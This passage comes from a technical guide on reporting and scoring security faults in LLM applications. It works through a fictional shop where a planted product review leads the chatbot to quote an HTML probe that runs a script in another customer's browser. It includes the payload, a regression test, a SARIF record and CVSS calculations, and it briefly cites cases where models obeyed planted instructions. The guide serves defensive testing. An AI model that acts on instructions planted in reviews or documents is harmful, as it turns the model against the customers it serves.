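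**Observed effect.** The report should include how long the effect took to appear. In Parameter's automatic attack on ChatGPT, Goyal saw the alert about four and a half seconds after opening the shared link. An engineer who closed the page after two seconds would have concluded that the attack no longer worked.

The tester should also name the rule that the effect breaks, because the same effect can be a fault in one product and intended behavior in another. If a conversation title can turn text green in the shop's log viewer, the viewer has failed to remove control characters. Under curl's policy, however, escape sequences in downloaded content are not a curl security problem, because curl is designed to show that content unchanged.

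**Proposed repair.** The guide on Stenberg's blog says that even a patch that gets 80% of the way is valuable, because it shows the maintainers what the reporter thinks is wrong. The engineer should treat the patch as a suggestion, since even a confidently written report can propose a harmful change, as curl's November reports showed.

### A poor report and the repair it leads to

Suppose the shop receives this report:

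> The chatbot output a script when I asked it to. This is critical because attackers could take over customer accounts.

Even if every sentence is true, the report proves only production, the first of the four levels. It leaves out whether the page ran the script or displayed it, so a reviewer could reasonably reject the report.

If an engineer does take it seriously, the obvious place to look is the model. The engineer adds "Never write HTML tags" to the system prompt and repeats the tester's request. The model declines, and the engineer closes the report. The line that displays replies still reads:

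`bubble.innerHTML = reply`

The shop still has the fault, and its assistant is less helpful because it can no longer tell a customer how to put a word in bold. The change may fail against text that comes from someone other than the user, as the stricter prompt in TicketOracle did when Llama 3.3 read the planted review. It could also stop working when the shop changes its model, and nobody would think to check because the report is marked as fixed.

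### The same fault, fully reported

A more careful tester investigates the fault on a private copy of the shop. They post a review containing a harmless image probe, then use a second account to ask the assistant to quote it. All names, versions and results in this example are invented.

**Title:** A product review can run a script in another customer's chat window

**Summary:** The chat window inserts the assistant's replies into the page as HTML. Someone who writes a product review can therefore run a script in the browser of a customer who asks about that product.

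| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected version | Web client 4.12.0, tested on 2 December 2026. The fault first appeared in 4.9.0. Version 4.8.2 displays the same reply as text. |
| Model name and settings | `example-model-2026-10`, temperature 0.7, system prompt revision 18, review search switched on. |
| Entry point | The text of a product review. Test account A posted it on hidden product 9041. Test account B then asked the assistant to quote the newest review of that product. |
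| Raw model output | Attached as `zq41-raw.txt`, saved before any processing: `Newest review: <img src="data:," onerror="document.documentElement.dataset.zq41='ran'"> Boils fast.` |
| Exact call at the sink | `bubble.innerHTML = reply`. The value of `reply` matched the attached file exactly. |
| Observed effect and level of proof | Within one second, the root element of B's page had the attribute `data-zq41="ran"`. This is level 4 (power): the shop allows only plain text in reviews, but A's review ran a script in B's page. |
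| Control run | The tester removed the `<` before `img` and sent the reply straight to the display code. The rest of the tag appeared as text, and the page did not gain the attribute. |
| Successes out of trials | 20 runs, each in a new conversation. The tag arrived intact in 14, and the script ran in all 14. The model left the tag out of the other six replies. |
| Preconditions | The attacker needs a customer account and a published review. The victim has to ask about the product but does not have to click anything. The test copy used the live site's content security policy, which allows inline scripts. |
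| Demonstrated impact | A's script changed one attribute in B's page. |
| Inferred impact, not tested | A script could probably read B's order history, because the page's own code can request it without another login. It could not read the login cookie, which the browser hides from scripts. |
| Code location | `renderReply` in `web/chat/render-reply.js`, line 42. The staff ticket page calls the same function. |
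| Proposed repair | Replace line 42 with `bubble.textContent = reply`. The design specifies plain-text replies. If the shop later wants formatting, it will need a sanitiser. |
| Data touched and cleanup | Two test accounts, one review and 21 conversations, including one from an initial trial. No real customer data. The tester deleted them all, and a search of reviews, chats and the search index for `zq41` found nothing. |

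The most useful fields for the repair are the saved reply, the call at the sink and the code location. With these, the engineer can reproduce the fault in seconds without querying the model. The trial counts show that the model, not the page, caused the six failed runs.

The two impact fields separate the demonstrated effect from the inferred one, which helps whoever sets the priority. If the shop's engineers know of a defence that would stop a script from reading an order history, they can correct the inference without questioning the demonstrated effect.

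The staff ticket page is easy to miss. Its users can probably see many customers' orders, so the same fault may do more harm there than in the customer's own window. The two pages share a function, but the ticket page may process the reply again after calling it, so the engineer should test both pages after the repair.

### A regression test from the saved output

A regression test checks that a repaired fault has not returned. The engineer can make one from the attached reply, using a test framework for JavaScript and a simulated browser page:

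```js
test('the chat window shows a saved reply as text', () => {
  const reply = readFileSync('tests/zq41-raw.txt', 'utf8')
  const bubble = document.createElement('div')

  renderReply(bubble, reply)

  expect(bubble.querySelector('img')).toBeNull()
  expect(bubble.textContent).toBe(reply)
})
```

The test loads the saved reply and passes it to the shop's display function. It fails if the page has created an image element from the reply or if the displayed text differs from the original. The text comparison would catch a repair that deletes the reply or encodes it twice.

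The engineer should run the test before changing line 42, to confirm that it fails, and again afterwards, to confirm that it passes. A test that passes on the faulty version doesn't detect the fault. The test must also import the shop's real `renderReply` function. If someone pastes a copy into the test file, the test will check only the copy, much as curl's bogus reproducers ran code unrelated to curl.

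The test doesn't run a model, so it gives the same result every time, and the shop can run it on every code change without paying for model usage. If the shop switches to a model that never quotes HTML, the test will still fail whenever someone reintroduces `innerHTML`, whereas a test that sent the original question to the new model would pass despite the fault.

The engineer can also use the saved reply to test any code that trims, converts or stores the reply before the page displays it. To do this, the engineer replaces the connection to the model provider with a stub that always returns the contents of `zq41-raw.txt`, then opens the chat in a test browser. If the application displays replies as they arrive, the stub should send the text in the same pieces each time.

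One saved reply covers only one kind of input. The engineer can add other files to the same test, such as a harmless sentence containing `5 < 6 & 7 > 2`, to check that the repair leaves ordinary text unchanged. The shop's order lookup and log export need separate tests.

### Private data in the evidence

The fields that help an engineer reproduce a fault can also expose private data. A full prompt may contain a customer's messages and earlier orders, as well as pages from internal documents. A tool log may include email addresses or access keys, and a screenshot may show the titles of unrelated chats.

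A tester cannot assume that a report will stay private. curl's policy is to publish every vulnerability report after handling it, valid or not. An older version of the policy required maintainers to remove sensitive details before publication. Since 26 October 2026, however, reporters have had to submit less serious vulnerabilities directly to a public issue tracker, so maintainers cannot remove anything from those reports before they become public. A tester who uses an AI tool to write the report may also be sending the logs to another company.

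The best solution is to reproduce the fault with invented data before collecting the evidence. The shop report above can include the complete reply because it contains only a test review. The report doesn't need the text of the system prompt, since the shop's engineers can look up revision 18.

When a fault first appears in a real conversation, the tester has to remove private data from the record without removing the text that triggers the fault. For example, if the surname `O'Neill` broke an order lookup and the tester replaces it with `[NAME]`, the apostrophe disappears and the lookup works. The tester should instead use an invented surname with an apostrophe in the same place, such as `O'Zqtest`. If the application shortens long values, the replacement should also have the same length as the original. The tester then repeats the component test with the edited text. If the fault no longer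 appears, the redaction removed something that triggers it. The report should note what was changed.

Some faults may depend on details that the tester can't identify or replace. The original record can then stay in the company's log, where existing access rules protect it. The report gives the record's number and the time of the event so that an engineer who already has access can look it up. The company should keep the record until the engineer has confirmed the repair, then delete it on the usual schedule.

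A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can show that the engineer and the tester have the same version of a record, but it does not safely hide a short private value. If a report publishes the hash of a full record and a copy with only a six-digit order number removed, anyone can try all one million numbers to find the one that produces the hash.

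## Machine-readable formats and severity scores

An engineer can repair the shop's review fault from the prose report. Other readers need only part of that report, in a form software can sort and match. Developers want an alert next to the faulty line, and a company that installs someone else's software wants to know whether its copy has the fault.

### Which format for which reader

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe the newest of the five formats below, which is for flaws in general-purpose AI systems.

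| Format | Main readers | What they learn | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIF | developers of the faulty program | which line has the fault and how the text reached it | 2.1.0, with corrections from 2023 |
| CVE record | anyone who needs to refer to the fault | a public number, the product and a short description | record format 5 |
| CSAF advisory | companies that use the product | which versions have the fault and what to install | 2.0, a standard since 2022 |
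| VEX statement | companies whose software contains the faulty part | whether the fault matters in that software | a type of statement that CSAF and other formats can carry |
| FLARE-AI report | AI developers, coordinators and incident databases | what went wrong and in which AI system | a demo since July 2026 |

The standards organisation OASIS maintains the SARIF and CSAF formats. *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) defines a format for the results of static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Testers can also use it to report faults they find by running a program. OASIS prepared a starter document for version 2.2 in October 2023, but GitHub's code scanning accepts only 2.1.0.

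The shop doesn't need a CVE record, a CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) advisory or a VEX statement for its own chat window, because nobody else runs that code. But thousands of separate sites may have installed Drupal's chatbot module. The number CVE-2026-84911 identifies the same fault for site owners and suppliers, and in scanner results. A CSAF file can list the faulty and repaired versions in a format that a company's software can check against its list of installed programs.

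A supplier uses VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to give a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier whose product includes the Drupal module but never uses the older agent setup could report "not affected" on the grounds that the faulty code never runs.

Another standard reason is that an attacker cannot control the faulty code. Suppliers of LLM applications should use it cautiously, because even when only the model's output reaches a sink, an attacker can influence that output through any review or document the model reads. An instruction in the system prompt is also a poor basis for claiming that the product already blocks the attack, as Llama 3.3's behavior in TicketOracle showed.

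### Reports on general-purpose AI systems

FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most identified the model only by name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model, such as through a website, an API or another company's product.

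A FLARE-AI report has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The system saves it as JSON-LD, a kind of JSON whose fields refer to shared definitions, so that different organisations' software can interpret them. The system can also suggest who should receive the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that the demo delivers reports to only a few organisations so far, so reporters have to download the file and send it to the others themselves. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring the system's effect on reporting and triage to future work.

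This format would suit the ChatGPT preview faults, because the faulty product was a general-purpose AI system. It would be a poor choice for the shop's review fault, because the model's developer would receive a report about a line of code that only the shop can change.

### The shop's finding in SARIF

The record below describes the review fault. As in the prose report, all the names and values are invented.

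```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": {
      "driver": {
        "name": "shop-output-tests",
        "rules": [{
          "id": "model-output-as-html",
          "shortDescription": {
            "text": "Model output inserted into a page as HTML"
          },
          "properties": {
            "tags": [
              "security",
              "external/cwe/cwe-079",
              "external/cwe/cwe-1426"
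            ],
            "security-severity": "5.3"
          }
        }]
      }
    },
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "model-output-as-html",
      "level": "error",
      "message": {
        "text": "The chat window inserts replies as HTML. See tests/zq41-raw.txt."
      },
      "locations": [{
        "physicalLocation": {
          "artifactLocation": { "uri": "web/chat/render-reply.js" },
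          "region": { "startLine": 42 }
        }
      }],
      "codeFlows": [{
        "threadFlows": [{
          "locations": [
            {
              "location": {
                "message": { "text": "The reply arrives" },
                "physicalLocation": {
                  "artifactLocation": { "uri": "web/chat/receive-reply.js" },
                  "region": { "startLine": 17 }
                }
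              }
            },
            {
              "location": {
                "message": { "text": "The page parses it as HTML" },
                "physicalLocation": {
                  "artifactLocation": { "uri": "web/chat/render-reply.js" },
                  "region": { "startLine": 42 }
                }
              }
            }
          ]
        }]
      }],
      "webRequest": {
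        "method": "POST",
        "target": "/api/chat",
        "body": { "text": "Quote the newest review of product 9041." }
      },
      "webResponse": {
        "statusCode": 200,
        "body": {
          "text": "Newest review: <img src=\"data:,\" onerror=\"document.documentElement.dataset.zq41='ran'\"> Boils fast."
        }
      },
      "partialFingerprints": {
        "primaryLocationLineHash": "7c1e09b4a6d2f583:1"
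      },
      "properties": {
        "model": "example-model-2026-10",
        "temperature": 0.7,
        "systemPromptRevision": 18,
        "trials": 20,
        "arrivedIntact": 14,
        "scriptRan": 14,
        "proofLevel": 4
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

A **rule** describes a type of fault, and each **result** describes one place where the tester found it. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* advises that rules should rarely change. A SARIF file for GitHub needs a `$schema` line with the address of the SARIF 2.1.0 definition.

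GitHub uses the **message** as the alert's title and shows only its first sentence when space is short, so the first sentence should name the fault. The **location** is the line to repair. GitHub uses only the first location listed, so the staff ticket page belongs in the separate `relatedLocations` field.

The **code flow** lists the steps that lead to the sink. In this case, the reply arrives and is displayed. The **web request** and **web response** hold the tester's question and the reply. The record leaves out the request's headers because they could contain the test account's login cookie.

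GitHub ignores some of this information, including the web request, the web response and the extra properties attached to the result. An engineer who opens only the GitHub alert won't see the reply or the trial counts, so the message includes the name of the saved reply file, which the regression test also uses.

The probe should not go in the message. SARIF messages can contain Markdown, so a badly written viewer could turn the reported HTML into a working element, which is the same kind of fault as the one in the shop's chat window.

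To identify the code the tester used, the record can also include the repository's address and a commit ID, the permanent identifier of one saved version. OASIS warns that a branch name may not be enough, because a Git branch always points to the latest commit.

### One fingerprint for one fault

A fingerprint is a value that software uses to recognise the same fault in later scans. In the shop's test, the script ran in 14 of 20 conversations. If the fingerprint were a hash of the model's reply, any change in wording would change the fingerprint, so one faulty line of code could appear as 14 alerts. If the replies included a planted value, there would certainly be 14 alerts, because the tester changes that value for every run.

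A better fingerprint combines the type of fault with the sink's location. GitHub does this by requiring the same rule identifier in every scan and comparing `primaryLocationLineHash`. GitHub's *About SARIF output* explains that this hash comes from the code around the reported line. If a developer adds three lines near the top of the file, the reported line moves from 42 to 45, but the hash can stay the same.

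File paths also have to stay the same between scans, because GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one when a result's path changes. If a record has no fingerprint, GitHub's upload action tries to calculate one from the source files. The API doesn't do this, so records uploaded through it without fingerprints may produce duplicate alerts.

SARIF also allows other named fingerprints. In *partialFingerprints*, a 2018 message about a draft of the standard, OASIS's committee said tools should not include anything that software could work out from the rest of the file. A partial fingerprint should therefore leave out the rule and the file path, which are already in the file. It only has to add something new, such as a hash of the surrounding code, which software can combine with the rule and path.

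The message text can also create duplicates. By default, GitHub's CodeQL analysis tool groups results with the same location and message template. A testing tool that follows this approach should keep prompts and replies out of the message.

Grouping by sink would make some research results easier to interpret, such as ChainFuzzer's total, which included different routes to the same tool. But it can also hide how many repairs are needed. If ten functions pass text to one shared helper that runs commands, fixing the helper may be enough, or each function may need its own change. The engineer should keep the separate code flows and retest each one before closing the alert.

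Outside testers often can't see the source code, so they can't report a line number. They can instead identify the fault by its URL, the part of the page and the fault type. GitHub won't display a result without a location, so someone at the company has to find the line before uploading the result.

### Facts without a standard field

SARIF has no field for several of the facts in the shop's report. Some existing fields look suitable but mean something else.

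| Fact | Misleading field | What that field means | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and settings | the tool's `version` | the version of the testing program | the result's `properties` |
| Success rate | the rule's `precision` | how often alerts from this rule are correct | separate counts in `properties` |
| Level of proof | the result's `level` | how severe the alert is | `properties` |
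| Control run | none | — | `properties`, or an attached file |

The shop's attack worked in 70% of trials, but the alert is correct every time because line 42 always inserts HTML. If the tester confused the success rate with precision and lowered the rule's precision to reflect the 70%, GitHub would rank a correct alert lower.

SARIF's `occurrenceCount` could hold the 14, but SARIF has no matching field for the 20 trials. The record above therefore stores separate counts of the trials, the replies that arrived intact and the scripts that ran. The property names for these counts aren't standard, so the shop has to explain them to anyone else who uses its files.

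The model version and the success rate can go in the written description of a CVE record. FLARE-AI is better suited to the model version because it was designed to collect such details.

### The sink's weakness number

The SARIF record has two CWE tags. CWE-79, cross-site scripting, means that a page treated data as code. CWE-1426 means that the data came from a model, but on its own it doesn't narrow the search much. The shop's chat window, order lookup and log export could all have that tag, but each needs a different repair: `textContent` for the chat window, a bound parameter for the order lookup and a list of arguments for the log export.

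One of the three vulnerabilities that GCVE lists under CWE-1426 is a security bypass in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, which the summary attributes to improper validation of AI output. An engineer cannot tell from that phrase whether the text reached a file, a terminal or an editor setting.

Because MITRE discourages using CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities, a public CVE record for a fault like the shop's should use CWE-79 and mention the model in its description. CSAF 2.0 allows only one CWE ID per vulnerability, and the sink's ID is again the better choice.

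The second tag is still useful inside the shop. The security team can use it to count how many of its injection faults involve model output, which would be hard if the records listed only "cross-site scripting".

Two other CWE numbers can be wrongly applied to line 42, which would be unsafe even if the prompt contained no hostile instruction. MITRE suggests CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injection attacks that add further prompts to a model's input or output. The newer CWE-1427 concerns the way an application builds a prompt, as CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* explains.

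### A score under CVSS 3.1

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. Many advisories still use version 3.1, and a typical reflected XSS fault has this vector, the short code from which the score follows:

`AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N`

| Part | Meaning | Weight |
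|---|---|---|
| `AV:N` | the attacker works over a network | 0.85 |
| `AC:L` | attack complexity is low | 0.77 |
| `PR:N` | the attacker needs no privileges | 0.85 |
| `UI:R` | another person has to take part | 0.62 |
| `S:C` | the harm reaches a second component, the browser | changes the formula |
| `C:L` and `I:L` | the attacker can read some private data and change some data | 0.22 each |
| `A:N` | the service remains available | 0 |

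The first four weights give the exploitability:

`8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84`

The impact is about 2.73, after leaving out a term too small to affect the result:

`7.52 × (1 − 0.78² − 0.029) ≈ 2.73`

The score is 1.08 times the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, or about 6.01. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so this becomes 6.1. If attack complexity is high, its weight falls from 0.77 to 0.44, the exploitability subscore falls to 1.62 and the score becomes 4.7. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, rates both scores as medium.

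A harmless probe should not lower the score, because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, tells analysts to score a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve. The shop's test changed only one attribute in the victim's page, and scoring that effect alone (`C:N/I:L`) would also give 4.7. The analyst can also include the loss of private data, which the tester inferred without reading anyone's orders.

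### Whether an unreliable model makes an attack complex

In the shop's 20 trials, the model left out the harmful tag six times, so some analysts might rate the attack complexity high. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives them some support. It reserves "low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, and uses "high" when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Here, the attacker can write the review but can't make the model quote it.

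The argument for low complexity is that the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after posting the review. Every customer who asks about the product starts another attempt. At a 70% success rate, the chance that the script runs for at least one of five customers is 99.8%:

`1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998`

Even at a 10% chance per customer, the chance of at least one success passes 90% after 22 customers. Low complexity is the better choice for this fault because the page fails every time it receives the tag, and the attacker can wait for another customer without extra effort.

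Version 4.0 deals with the problem more directly by splitting the old metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only defences an attacker has to get around. FIRST says this metric doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A new metric, attack requirements, covers other conditions that affect whether an attack succeeds. FIRST's example is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order, so the attacker may have to try several times.

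An unreliable model resembles a race condition more than a defence, so it bears on the attack requirements metric. FIRST sets this metric to "none" if the attack works in "all or most instances", which includes an attack that works in 14 out of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so "none" isn't certain. A fault that works in 10% of runs would have a stronger case for "present".

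High complexity would be reasonable if the attacker had to bypass a product's built-in content filter each time. The attacker doesn't have to do this when a customer makes an ordinary request to quote a review.

FIRST tells analysts to assume that a system has any particular configuration an attack requires. An analyst should therefore score TicketOracle as if it used a model that follows the attacker's instructions, even though GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused them. A company that uses a more resistant model can reflect this in its own environmental score, but it should check that score whenever the model changes.

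Drupal gave its chatbot fault 10 points out of 25 on its own scale, which is not comparable with CVSS. *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* rates access as "complex", meaning a process with several steps and many dependencies. The advisory doesn't separate the prompt injection's contribution to that rating from that of the unusual configuration, so it doesn't settle how analysts should treat an unreliable model.

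### The review fault under CVSS 4.0

Version 4.0 also distinguishes passive from active participation by the victim. FIRST classifies most stored XSS as passive because the victim only has to open a page normally. The shop's customer asks an ordinary question without knowing about the attack, so passive fits here too.

The attacker needs a customer account to post a review. According to FIRST, an account that people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege. If anyone can register and post, the vector is:

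`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:L/SI:L/SA:N`

`AT:N` means the attack has no special requirements. The three parts that begin with V describe harm to the vulnerable system, and those that begin with S describe harm to other systems, here the customer's browser. This vector scores 5.3, which is medium.

| Change to the vector | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3 | medium |
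| the victim takes part actively (`UI:A`) | 5.1 | medium |
| only approved buyers can post reviews (`PR:L`) | 5.1 | medium |
| attack requirements are present (`AT:P`) | 2.3 | low |
| attack complexity is high (`AC:H`) | 2.3 | low |

The dispute about unreliable models therefore matters more in version 4.0. In version 3.1 it changed the score by 1.4 points and left the severity at medium, but in version 4.0 it changes the score by three points and reduces the severity to low. The score is the same whether the analyst attributes the unreliability to attack complexity or attack requirements.

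Analysts also disagree about which system XSS harms. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion on the XWiki software forum, a contributor asks why a published example lists no direct effect on a web application's confidentiality when the script could read content and act as the victim. The shop example scores 5.3 whether both low impacts are assigned to the browser or to the shop's own system. The disagreement matters more when an analyst rates an impact as high, as the contributor says XWiki's developers usually do.

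FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector. It also recommends labelling a score CVSS-B if it is based only on the fault's fixed properties. A CVSS-BT score adds current attacks to those properties. The same fault would score 2.1 if someone had published proof-of-concept code but nobody had reported an attack or an easy-to-use attack tool.

GitHub's `security-severity` field holds only a number and applies to every result under the same rule. If the log export also inserted model output unsafely, it would need its own rule, because running commands on the server could do far more harm than running a script in one customer's browser. The tester can put the vector in the rule's help text and the success rate, 14 out of 20, in the alert's message, where whoever sets the priority will see both.
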